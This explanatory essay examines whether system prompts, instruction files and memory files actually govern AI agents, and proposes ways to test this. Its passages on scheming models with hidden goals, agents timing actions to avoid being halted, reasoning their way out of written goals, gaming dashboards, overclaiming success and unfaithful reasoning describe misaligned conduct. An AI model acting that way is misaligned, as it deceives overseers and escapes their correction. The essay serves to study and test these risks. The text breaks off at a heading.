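# Do Written Goals Govern AI Agents? System Prompts, Memory Files and Instruction Documents as Guides to Planning and Task Completion

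## What is a stored goal, and what would it mean for it to govern an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so the model can use tools, receive the results and act again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A programmer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for hours, before reporting back.

Instead of retraining a model for each new job, people write down what they want, and the software adds that text to the model's input. A *stored goal* is a statement of what an agent should achieve or avoid that exists as text outside the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned). Anyone who can open the file can read the goal and change it, which is why some people expect stored goals to make agents safer. Whether they do depends on how much the text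 affects the agent's behaviour, which nobody can learn by reading the file.

Take an invented case. A software company puts an agent in charge of its help desk. The agent can read the ticket queue, assign tickets to staff, edit help pages and send email. Its goal file contains three sentences:

> Cut the time customers wait for a first reply. Never contact customers directly. Stop when the median wait has been under two hours for seven days.

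### From model to agent

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another sequence. Its input at one step is called the *context*, and every model has a maximum context length. The model's weights stay the same between calls, but it keeps nothing else, so any other information must be supplied again as text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless" for this reason.

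The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, supplies that text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses, the smallest roughly 100 lines long, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness by what it should ideally do, which is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing misleading. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it more neutrally as whatever determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop.

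The loop itself is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, and Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the same design out as an algorithm. At the help desk it would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the goal file and the message that starts the run.
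2. The model returns some text and perhaps a request to use a tool, such as "list all open tickets".
3. The harness carries out the request and adds both the request and its result to the record.
4. The harness sends the whole record, now longer, back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it. The harness shows that message to the user and waits.

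At step forty, the model receives the goal again, along with thirty-nine steps of other text, because it does not remember the goal from step one. The goal therefore has to take effect afresh at every step. In the algorithm that Tirmazi and colleagues give, the loop stops when the model requests no tool, a condition that does not refer to the goal.

### Where goals sit

The *system prompt* is the operator's text, which the harness puts at the front of every call. It is meant to take priority over the text that follows. Bolin lists the roles that OpenAI's interface assigns to text, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant.

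A *project instruction file* holds rules for one body of work, and the harness supplies it in every session. It often lacks the standing of the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code delivers its file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message after the system prompt and treats it as "context, not enforced configuration". OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex looks for files named AGENTS.md and joins them in order, from the top of the project down to the folder where the user started Codex.

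A *memory file* carries notes from one session to the next, and the agent usually writes it. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of its memory index at the start of a session. The longer notes listed in the index stay on disk until the agent opens them.

*Plans and to-do lists* are also the agent's own text. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan, and because tool calls go into the record, later calls to the model include the plan. The last kind is *supplied documents*, such as a service agreement in a shared folder. The model receives such a document only when the agent opens it, and it arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank below instructions. So the instruction "never contact customers directly" has a different standing in each of these places.

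*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of outside storage to a shopping list, which turns a hard problem of recall into an easier one of recognition. The comparison is good, but it leaves open whether an agent acts on the goal it has stored.

### What it means to govern

A stored goal *governs* an agent's behaviour to the extent that changing only the goal changes the behaviour as the new goal requires. If the help-desk manager edits "two hours" to "four hours", the agent should stop after the first seven days with a median under four hours.

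Models produce somewhat different output each time, so the comparison has to run over many trials. Let *g* be the old goal and *g′* the new one, and let *c*(*g′* | *g*) be the share of runs in which the agent does what *g′* requires while the file contains *g*. For that particular edit, then:

degree of governing = *c*(*g′* | *g′*) − *c*(*g′* | *g*)

The second term, the baseline, is how often the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose 97 of 100 runs contain no customer contact when the file bans it, and 95 of 100 contain none when the ban is removed. Compliance is 97%, but the ban accounts for only two percentage points of it. The result also applies only to the edit tested. An agent could follow a change from two hours to four but ignore an instruction to make customers wait longer.

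Xu and Wu (2026) come close to running this test in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while the existing code used another, for example printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project under two conditions, which differed only in whether the user's own instruction file included one extra sentence. That sentence gave existing code precedence over documentation and told the agent to report any conflict. Adding it raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, so the formula above gives 87.2 percentage points as the extent to which the sentence governed those choices.

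That is a large effect, but the sentence contains two instructions, and some of the effect may come from the instruction to look for conflicts. This is unlikely for Claude Code, which mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs without the sentence, but plausible for Codex, which mentioned it in 2 of 80. The study also concerns coding conventions in short tasks, which are quite different from an open-ended goal that an agent pursues for a week.

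The presence of a stored goal in the session is the first of three things that can be mistaken for governing the agent. Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files in the current session. A file missing from that list cannot guide the agent in that session, but a file on the list may still have no effect.

An agent may also be able to recite the text. OpenAI suggests that users check their set-up by asking Codex to summarise its current instructions. This is a sensible way to check that the instructions have loaded, but it is a poor test of anything else. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, Claude Code could correctly state that the existing code used logging and then write the new code with print. This broke no instruction, because none told it to follow the existing code, but it shows that an agent can describe a text accurately and still act against it.

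The third is that the agent's behaviour happens to agree with the text. The help-desk agent might send no email to customers because training made it cautious about email, because shuffling the staff rota was enough to clear the queue, or because the company had removed its email tool. Anthropic recommends hard controls of this last kind for anything an agent must never do, because they hold whatever the model outputs. They are a good idea, but when one of them is what prevents the email, the harness is governing the agent and the sentence in the file has no effect.

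If the system prompt and the goal file both ban contact with customers, deleting just one ban may not change the agent's behavior, so under this definition neither text would seem to govern the agent. The remedy is to change both at once and attribute any effect to the two together.

### Targets, constraints and completion criteria

The three sentences in the help-desk file do different jobs, and each calls for different evidence.

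"Cut the time customers wait" is a *target*. It gives a direction, which an agent can follow well or badly. Shorter waits alone are weak evidence that the target governs the agent, because waits also fall in a quiet week. Better evidence is which action the agent chooses when it has several options, and whether its choices change when the target changes.

"Never contact customers directly" is a *constraint*. It applies at every step, and a single email to a customer breaks it. An agent's compliance is weak evidence that the constraint governs its behavior unless the agent had a chance to break the rule and something to gain from doing so.

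"Stop when the median wait has been under two hours for seven days" is a *completion criterion*. It concerns one decision, when to stop, and the agent can get it wrong by quitting on day five or by continuing into day twelve.

An agent may therefore follow one sentence and neglect the others. It can also satisfy one sentence in a way that works against another. If the agent sends every easy ticket to the front of the queue and leaves the hardest third unanswered for days, the median wait will be short enough to meet the completion criterion, but many customers will wait longer than before.

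Products sometimes combine these jobs. Codex has a goal mode in which, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the same text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion. One example is a goal to bring a home page's loading time below one second. An OpenAI template separates the jobs, with one slot for the objective and another for a "verifiable end state". Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the guide to a similar command in Claude Code, recommends a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints that matter along the way. The help-desk file doesn't fully meet that standard because it gives no source for the median.

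### Six links from the file to the behaviour

For the goal file to govern the help desk, six links have to hold: storage, delivery, retention, priority, planning and the judgement of completion.

*Storage* fails when nobody saves the goal to a file. Suppose the manager types the ban on contacting customers into the chat on Monday. The agent starts with a fresh context on Tuesday, so the ban is gone unless someone or the agent saved it. Claude Code writes notes for itself, but not in every session, and the notes are in the model's wording, so "Never contact customers" might become "manager prefers no direct contact".

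Text in a file can still fail to reach the model, which is a failure of *delivery*. Claude Code does not load a ban on line 240 of its memory index at the start of a session. Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports or links to it. The main agent may also hand part of the work to subagents. Most subagents do not receive the main agent's memory, so one that drafts replies may never have had the ban in its context.

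*Retention* becomes a problem when a run grows long. Before the record exceeds the context limit, the harness replaces it with something shorter, usually a summary, in a step called *compaction*. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a Codex session in which the user asks for a fix to an error in one file. The agent finds the fault, patches it and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the record over the threshold for compaction. Later calls contain the decision about the fix, the details of the test failure or the user's original request only if compaction keeps them. Claude Code reads the main project file from disk again after compaction, but it cannot reload instructions that exist only in the conversation this way.

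Now suppose the context contains both the ban and a ticket that ends "please ring me today". *Priority* determines which one prevails. The order of roles should settle this case, since the ticket arrives as tool output. It helps less when two rules have the same rank, and Anthropic warns that Claude may then "pick one arbitrarily".

A goal can pass all these tests and still be dropped during *planning*. The agent's plan might include "send a holding reply to everyone who has waited more than an hour". This step would break the constraint, but it would also cut the measured wait almost at once if the dashboard counts a holding reply as a first reply. Nothing in the basic loop compares the plan with the goal file, and each later call receives the plan as recent, specific text about what to do next.

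The last link is the *judgement of completion*. In the basic loop, the run ends when the model stops requesting tools. The newer goal commands add a check. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and judges the goal met, not yet met, or impossible. It cannot run commands or open files, so if the help-desk agent wrote that the median had been low all week after looking at five days of figures, the second model could catch the mistake only if the figures were in the conversation. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes Codex as looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget, so a run can end without the agent having reached the goal.

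People can check storage, delivery and most of retention by reading the files and the text that the harness sends. One exception is OpenAI's compaction service, which returns part of its result in encrypted form. People can check priority, planning and completion only by observing what the agent does. An email to a customer could result from a break at any of the first five links, and each break needs a different fix. For example, wording the goal more clearly will not help if the goal file never loaded.

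### Task belief

To complete a task, an agent needs an accurate picture of where things stand as well as a criterion for completion. An agent's *task belief* is what its reports and choices imply about what the task is, how far the agent has got and whether the task is done. The term is neutral on whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

Suppose the help-desk agent stops on day five. It may have misread a chart and mistaken five days for seven, in which case its task belief was false but the criterion may still have governed its decision. Or it may have counted five days correctly and stopped anyway, in which case the criterion did not govern. The outcome is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to check what the agent reported before it stopped, using the *trajectory*, the full record of its steps, tool calls and observations. Even that may not be enough, because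 an agent's reports can conflict with its choices, as when it announces that it has met the goal but keeps reassigning tickets.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends detecting any gap between what the agent claims and the actual state, and verifying that state with ordinary code. At the help desk, a short script could compute the seven medians and determine whether the agent should stop, but not whether the agent had served the customers in the hardest third of the queue.

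## Why expect the written goal to be the agent's goal, and what competes with it?

A manager who writes a goal into an agent's goal file assumes that the agent will adopt it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) defend that assumption in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They think agents with written goals greatly reduce the risk that people will lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

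### Sentences as beliefs, desires and plans

In these agents, the harness keeps one or more files of ordinary sentences and uses each sentence for a particular purpose. It records summaries of what the agent observes. When a plan is due, it sends the model those summaries and the sentences about the agent's goals, then stores the model's plan as more sentences.

On this account, a stored sentence works as a belief if the software presents it to the model as a fact about the situation, and as a desire if the software presents it as something to bring about. We can then predict the agent's actions from its beliefs and desires, as we usually can with people. Philosophers call this everyday way of predicting people folk psychology. The argument requires only that agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do.

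If the written goal is the agent's goal, anyone who reads the file learns what the agent is trying to achieve. The goal would also be separate from the plan. The agent works out its plan from the goal and the circumstances, so when circumstances change, it can drop the plan and keep the goal.

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). Its 25 agents all ran on gpt3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each agent began with one paragraph of backstory. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. The software split each paragraph at its semicolons and entered each piece as a memory.

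After that, everything the agent observed went into the same list, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. The list soon grew too long for the model's context, so the software scored every memory against the current situation and sent only the top of the ranking:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software rescales recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions from its recent memories, a step called reflection. The stream includes these conclusions and the agent's plan for the day, which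 the agent can revise as things happen.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intent to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café from five to seven on 14 February. She invited friends and customers and spent the previous afternoon decorating, and five agents came at five. The researchers had set only one other thing for this episode, which was that an agent called Maria had a crush on another called Klaus. Maria invited him to the party.

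This is decent evidence that a stored goal can govern an agent's behavior. Without that sentence, Isabella would be very unlikely to have thrown a party at that place and time. But no training had made the model averse to parties, and no other instruction competed with this one. The evaluation also measured how believable the agents were, not how faithfully they pursued a goal. One of the most common errors was overly formal speech, which Park and colleagues attributed to the model's instruction tuning (training on examples of following instructions). This fault was small, but it came from the model's weights, and the agents' backstories did not remove it.

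Smallville also shows a limit to how far software can make an agent follow a goal. Users give an agent an order by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user told John Lin in this way that he would run against Sam Moore in the local election, he decided to stand and informed his wife and son. The software can guarantee that a sentence arrives with a label such as "inner voice" or "goal", but how the model responds to the label depends on its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the architecture enforces the roles of the stored sentences. This seems to me too strong, because the architecture enforces only the delivery of the sentences and their labels.

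### Three problems that written goals are supposed to solve

In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust its weights towards higher scores. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the score fails to capture what they wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, people can instead write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense to rule out flipping the brick.

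Even when the reward is sound, a system can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. One system trained to open chests with keys, in an environment with many chests and few keys, kept collecting keys when it had far more than it could use. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop once it has enough. A system that has learned to seek yellow diagonal lines may pursue either the yellow object or the diagonal one when it has to choose, but people can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

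The third problem is that people cannot read a neural network's reasons from its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this is also true of language agents. They point out that people explain a colleague's behaviour without reading neurons, and that an agent's stored goals and plans supply the same sort of explanation. They add that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably track how the plan would change in other circumstances. This empirical claim is close to the definition of governing, but they report no experiment to support it.

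The training history of the model at the centre of the agent weakens the first two answers. The paper itself cites a case of goal misgeneralisation in which InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, explained how to steal without getting caught. It also cites models that learned to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. Writing down the Lego goal means developers don't have to design a Lego reward, but it does not undo what the model learned from earlier rewards. The problem has grown since 2023 because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on the kinds of long task that agents do.

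How much the argument relies on text governing behaviour is easiest to see in its numbers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all conditional on AGI arriving:

- 40% that systems which do not seek power are much harder to build than comparable ones which might;
- 65% that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking;
- 40% that this grows until it permanently disempowers humanity;
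- 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplied together, these figures come to about 10%. They argue that language agents should lower the first and third very substantially and the second moderately. If that means dividing the first and third by ten and the second by two, the risk falls about 200-fold, to 0.05%. If it means halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter, the risk falls about fivefold, to 1.9%. No measurements support one interpretation over the other.

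The philosopher Inchul Yum objects that if an agent is easy to direct in plain language, malicious people can easily direct it too. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, shares the concern but replies that Yum's comparison leaves out the catastrophes that better control would prevent. Both assume that written goals make agents easier to align.

### Does the sentence mean what it appears to mean?

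A sentence in a file may not affect an agent the way its plain English meaning suggests. For example, a programmer could wrap an agent's task list in a function that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when the agent retrieves it. The file would contain "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent would write the poem.

The two philosophers accept the example and say that their main claim still holds. They grant that a reader needs to know the architecture, but argue that for any particular language agent, the reader can work out from it a function that translates each stored sentence into what it amounts to for that agent. In this case the function is negation, so a stored plan not to write the poem amounts to a plan to write it. Anyone who knows this can still read the agent's goals, and can set a goal by storing its opposite.

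The reply works for the poem because the reversal is in a few lines of code that a programmer can inspect. It works much less well for a distortion in the weights. Training might, for example, leave the help-desk model treating "never contact customers directly" as "don't contact customers unless they ask". No line of code would contain that rule, so someone could recover the translation only by watching the agent handle many tickets, including some from customers who ask for a call. The translation function would then summarize behavior already observed, and the file would not have helped anyone predict it.

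### What if the model has plans of its own?

The most serious of the worries Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider at the end concerns a future model they call GPT-10, which has developed its own goals. When the software prompts it for a plan for a Valentine's party, it returns one that secretly serves those goals.

They answer that the prompts contain no sign that the model's output steers an agent, so the model has no reason to mislead and no basis for choosing answers that would help. And because its weights do not change while the agent runs, a long-term scheme would have to be recorded in the memory file, where people could read it.

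The first answer works for Smallville, where a typical request was to rate the importance of a memory, but not for Codex or Claude Code. Their contexts contain tool descriptions and the results of the model's own tool calls, from which a model could easily infer that it is running inside an agent. The point about memory is better but incomplete. A scheme can reappear at every step without being stored if the weights lead the model to it whenever it meets the same sort of situation.

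They also propose three possible safeguards. The first is to improve agents' memory and tools while leaving the underlying model at about the level of GPT-4. The second is to have GPT-4 grade each plan for danger before the agent acts. The third is to let an action go ahead only if, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. Developers have plainly not followed the first suggestion. The other two remain available, although ten copies with the same weights may share the same fault.

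A related worry is that the written reasoning behind a plan might not be what produced the plan. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would argue for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply underestimates how much text an agent takes in from strangers. For example, a help-desk agent reads users' tickets, and a ticket that says "I think you're allowed to ring me" contains such a hint. As for the second reply, their GPT-4 test was informal, and they give no figures.

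Their last case is an agent running a submersible that mines the seabed, out of reach of its overseers. The agent discovers an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They concede a "real danger" that the agent would keep mining, though they think a human might do the same, and they expect that it would at least write out its reasons. I find this concession more important than they do. An agent that keeps mining may be doing exactly what its file requires, so a written goal can govern an agent completely and still lead to a disaster that the goal's author never considered.

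Goldstein's later work is less hopeful about alignment in general. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list challenges to alignment, one of which is that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. This is compatible with the case for language agents over other designs, but it is in tension with the idea that people can simply tell an agent what to want.

### Where else goals come from

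The file is one of several sources of an agent's goals. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, teaches it to continue text as people with many different aims would. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adds tendencies such as being cautious, giving answers that raters approve of, and persisting on problems whose solutions can be checked. At run time, the developer's prompt and the user's request state goals in words, and those goals may differ.

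Goals can also arise during the work. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and this reasoning can introduce goals that are not in their instructions. The help-desk agent might reason that the manager will halt the run if the median rises, and so begin to time its updates for quiet hours. Continued learning can also change what a goal means without changing its wording. If the agent writes in its memory file that automated status messages do not count as contact, the ban on contacting customers now allows messages that it used to forbid.

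So far, models mostly do what their prompts say, which supports the view that the written goal is the agent's goal. Training has taught them to follow instructions, and on ordinary tasks the other sources of goals seldom conflict strongly with the prompt. But the prompt's influence depends on the same weights that encode the competing goals, and further training could strengthen either side.

A more speculative argument concerns agents that reason about their goals. To do a long task well, an agent has to ask why it is doing each part. For example, it might be sorting tickets to shorten the queue, and shortening the queue because that is the goal in its file. Agents normally stop asking there, but one could go on to ask why it follows the file. The file doesn't contain the answer, because whatever makes the agent follow it is in the weights. The agent might conclude that its real goal is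 to be helpful, or that a sentence a script keeps inserting into its context deserves no special respect. It might equally conclude that its developers intended it to follow such sentences, and continue the task.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks discourages agents from abandoning them, since doing so scores badly. But this pressure fades once agents stop abandoning tasks in training, so their tendency to stay on task may be only just strong enough for the situations that training contained. The same training also rewards careful thought about what a task is for. An agent with a memory file could carry one odd conclusion into every later session. All this is conjecture about agents that reason about themselves longer and more freely than a help-desk agent needs to.

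### The written specification as one hypothesis among several

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) addresses this question by predicting the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary system that does the work of a research engineer. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Agent-3's developers train it mainly on hard tasks with automated scoring. They also grade some of its behaviour against written principles, but these are relevant to only a small share of the training tasks. Agent-3 stores its memories as strings of numbers that people cannot read, so it lacks the readable files that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on.

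Under the "written goal specification" hypothesis, the system ends up with the goals set out in the documents, and follows them even where they differ from what the developers meant or where something else would earn more reward. Kokotajlo counts both system prompts and the documents that guide training among these documents. A training document affects the agent only through the weights, so editing it changes nothing until the developers train the model again, whereas editing a system prompt can change the agent's next step.

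One reason to expect the system to adopt the written goal is that the specification may feature prominently in training, and the company is trying to make the system follow it. However, the scoring is imperfect. A grader that cannot tell honesty from the appearance of honesty will reward both, and if honesty ever reduces the system's reward, further training should gradually remove it. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that such conflicts may be too rare in training to matter. A more optimistic objection is that a system clever enough to follow the specification could work out what its writers intended, and might follow that instead of the literal text.

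Instead of the written goals, the system might adopt the developers' intentions, a distorted version of the specification, reward itself, or some proxy that correlated with reward in training. Kokotajlo gives a 25% chance that written goals will feature prominently in the true account of Agent-3's behaviour, and two colleagues give 5% and 40%. For a distorted version of the documents or the intentions, the three give 70%, 40% and 50%. The forecasters stress that these are guesses. The categories overlap, so the figures need not add up to 100%.

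The three agree most closely on what the forecast calls an *if-else compromise*, in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. They give it 80%, 90% and 80%. The system might obey the specification whenever the text plainly forbids or requires something, and otherwise do whatever training rewarded. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that avoids blatantly violating its lofty mission but does whatever is most profitable where the mission leaves room for debate.

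### What each view predicts

An agent that obeys a harmless instruction on a short task is consistent with all of these views. They predict different behavior when the goal changes or when following it means giving something up.

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, the agent will start ringing customers, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, when the help-desk manager replaces "never contact customers directly" with "ring customers whenever that saves time". The calls will appear in its stored plan before it makes them. When it does something unexpected, the cause will usually be in the text, perhaps a false belief or a badly worded goal.

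If training competes with the file, the agent will follow a new goal written there less reliably when it goes against the model's habits, and models from different developers will depart from that goal in different ways.

An agent that pursues reward or a proxy for it will try to improve whatever looks like a score, which at the help desk is the median on the dashboard. Changing what the dashboard counts is then likely to alter the agent's behaviour more than rewriting the target does, and the agent is likely to be quick to report success whenever nobody can easily check.

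The if-else compromise implies that an agent would follow some instructions in the file more reliably than others. It would probably obey the flat ban on contact even when that slows the work down. But "cut the time customers wait" is open to interpretation, so it would probably do little to restrain an agent that has found an easy way to improve its figures.

An agent that reasons its way out of a written goal would look obedient at first. Its behavior should change after it reasons about why it has the goal at all. If it saves its conclusion, the change should persist in later sessions even though nobody has edited the written goal.

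## How can one test whether a stored goal governs?

The most direct test is to change the goal file and run the agent again. Suppose the help-desk manager writes two files that differ in one sentence. In file A she tells the agent to start with the oldest ticket, and in file B with the easiest. She runs the agent 100 times with each file, using the same model, tools and queue. The basic measure is the degree of governing defined earlier, which here is the probability of the A-action (starting with the oldest ticket) under file A minus its probability under file B.

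If the agent takes the A-action in 90 of 100 runs under file A and in 70 of 100 under file B, its adherence to file A looks like 90%, but the choice of file accounts for only 20 percentage points. If the agent starts with the easiest ticket, as file B instructs, in the other 30 runs under file B, it obeys that file only 30% of the time.

With 100 runs per file, the 95% confidence interval around those 20 points is about 9 to 31. With ten runs per file, it would include zero. The figure also describes the runs as a group. Whether the file made the difference in one particular run is a harder question. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) treats it formally, as the question of what report the user would have received under the same conditions after a different prompt. Because nobody can repeat the original run exactly, the method infers its conditions and simulates the report.

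Swapping the stored goal for another tests every link from the file to the action at once. If the swap has almost no effect, one of those links has failed, but the test cannot show which one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) includes a reversal test of this kind, with the new goal in the system prompt.

### Other ways to disturb the goal

Swapping two goals doesn't show what the agent would do with neither, so the manager can also delete the sentence. If the agent starts with the oldest ticket in 88 of 100 runs when no file mentions order, file A raises that rate by only 2 points and file B lowers it by 18. During a long run, she can delete the sentence halfway through and restore it later. If the behaviour changes and then changes back, the sentence is a more likely cause than something like a growing queue. This design is good for testing delivery and retention, but it can miss a real effect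 if the agent copied the sentence into its plan or memory file before she deleted it.

To test whether an agent retains a goal and gives it priority, one can keep the goal in place and add text that pushes against it, such as ten tickets in a row demanding a phone call. One then has to compare these runs with runs that have the same goal but no such tickets. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) score a simulated share trader by how far its goal-aligned investments under pressure fall short of those it makes without pressure. An agent that gives way would get the same score whether it weighed the goal and overrode it or lost track of it. An agent that keeps to the goal may only be repeating its earlier steps.

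Payoff reversal tests planning by changing the facts so that the same objective requires the opposite act. For example, passing tickets to the night team might shorten waits in one version of a help desk and lengthen them in another. An agent that plans from its target will use the night team only where that shortens waits. An agent that passes tickets on in both versions may be acting from habit or may have missed the difference, so the experimenter also has to check what the agent took the facts to be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tried a payoff reversal on models playing a trader, but the checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

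### Comparing what the agent writes with what it does

The remaining designs can keep the goal unchanged and look for a mismatch between two records of the same run. Comparing the trajectory with the plan tests the link from plan to action, but not the link from goal to plan, since an agent can faithfully carry out a plan that breaks its goal. A match also doesn't prove that the plan guided the steps, because the same model produced both and might have chosen the same steps without a plan. Editing the plan and checking whether the steps change is a stronger test.

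Comparing the agent's report with the state of the world tests whether the agent judged completion correctly, though a false report alone doesn't show whether the agent was mistaken or claimed more than it knew. A correct final state may also not show how the agent reached it. For example, a median under two hours would be no evidence that the agent had left customers alone. When *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted a success only if the agent had also followed proper procedure, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%.

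Researchers can also look inside the model with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe could test whether a ban on contacting customers is still represented in the model when it chooses its next step, which bears on retention and the start of planning. But finding the ban represented there would not show that it affects the choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with behavioural tests. It also reports attempts to alter the activations directly, but these did not settle whether the represented information affects the model's choices.

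Asking an agent what its goal was gives only weak evidence that the goal governed its actions, although it is much easier than testing. Shkolnikov's guessing game shows why. Two open-weight models received ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run reached that point with the same transcript, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. Yet when asked later, the models named options across the whole range. When the transcript stated the secret choice in advance, they gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. An agent that states its goal at the end of a run may likewise have just read it from the context.

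### Separating inability from neglect

An agent may fail to do what its file requires because it lacks the ability. If the help-desk agent cannot compute a median, changing the threshold from two hours to four will have little effect on what it does, even if it tries to follow the file.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing an agent with itself at full effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

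GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the agent's capabilities − random performance)

Each term is an average over many runs. A score of 1 means the agent uses all its ability, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, an agent's skills would let it reach 18 cm, and it reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A less skilled agent that could reach only 16.5 cm, and does, scores 1, even though its tower is lower.

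The experiments use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the information-gathering task, the agent has to build the highest possible two-block tower from three, four or five blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful agent measures several times. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers first asked it only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest.

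A second task, on cognitive effort, gives the heights and asks how to make two towers as close in height as possible. The plan-and-execute task also requires building them, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of an interruption by a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with the noisy measurements.

None of the eight models was clearly fully goal-directed on information gathering or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking more.

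The scores differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as in isolation. GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of its estimated ability.

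These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the method matters more now than the scores. It assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a long task, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. They also note that training may have given the models other aims, such as finishing quickly, which would lower their scores on this test.

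The swap is still needed because the formula compares the agent with random action, while the swap compares it with the same agent under another file. An agent that builds high towers out of habit could score 1 even if the instruction had no effect. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds support for measuring ability and tendency separately, because including models' propensities, such as risk aversion, improved predictions of their task performance.

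### Habits, unclear wording and suspicion of a test

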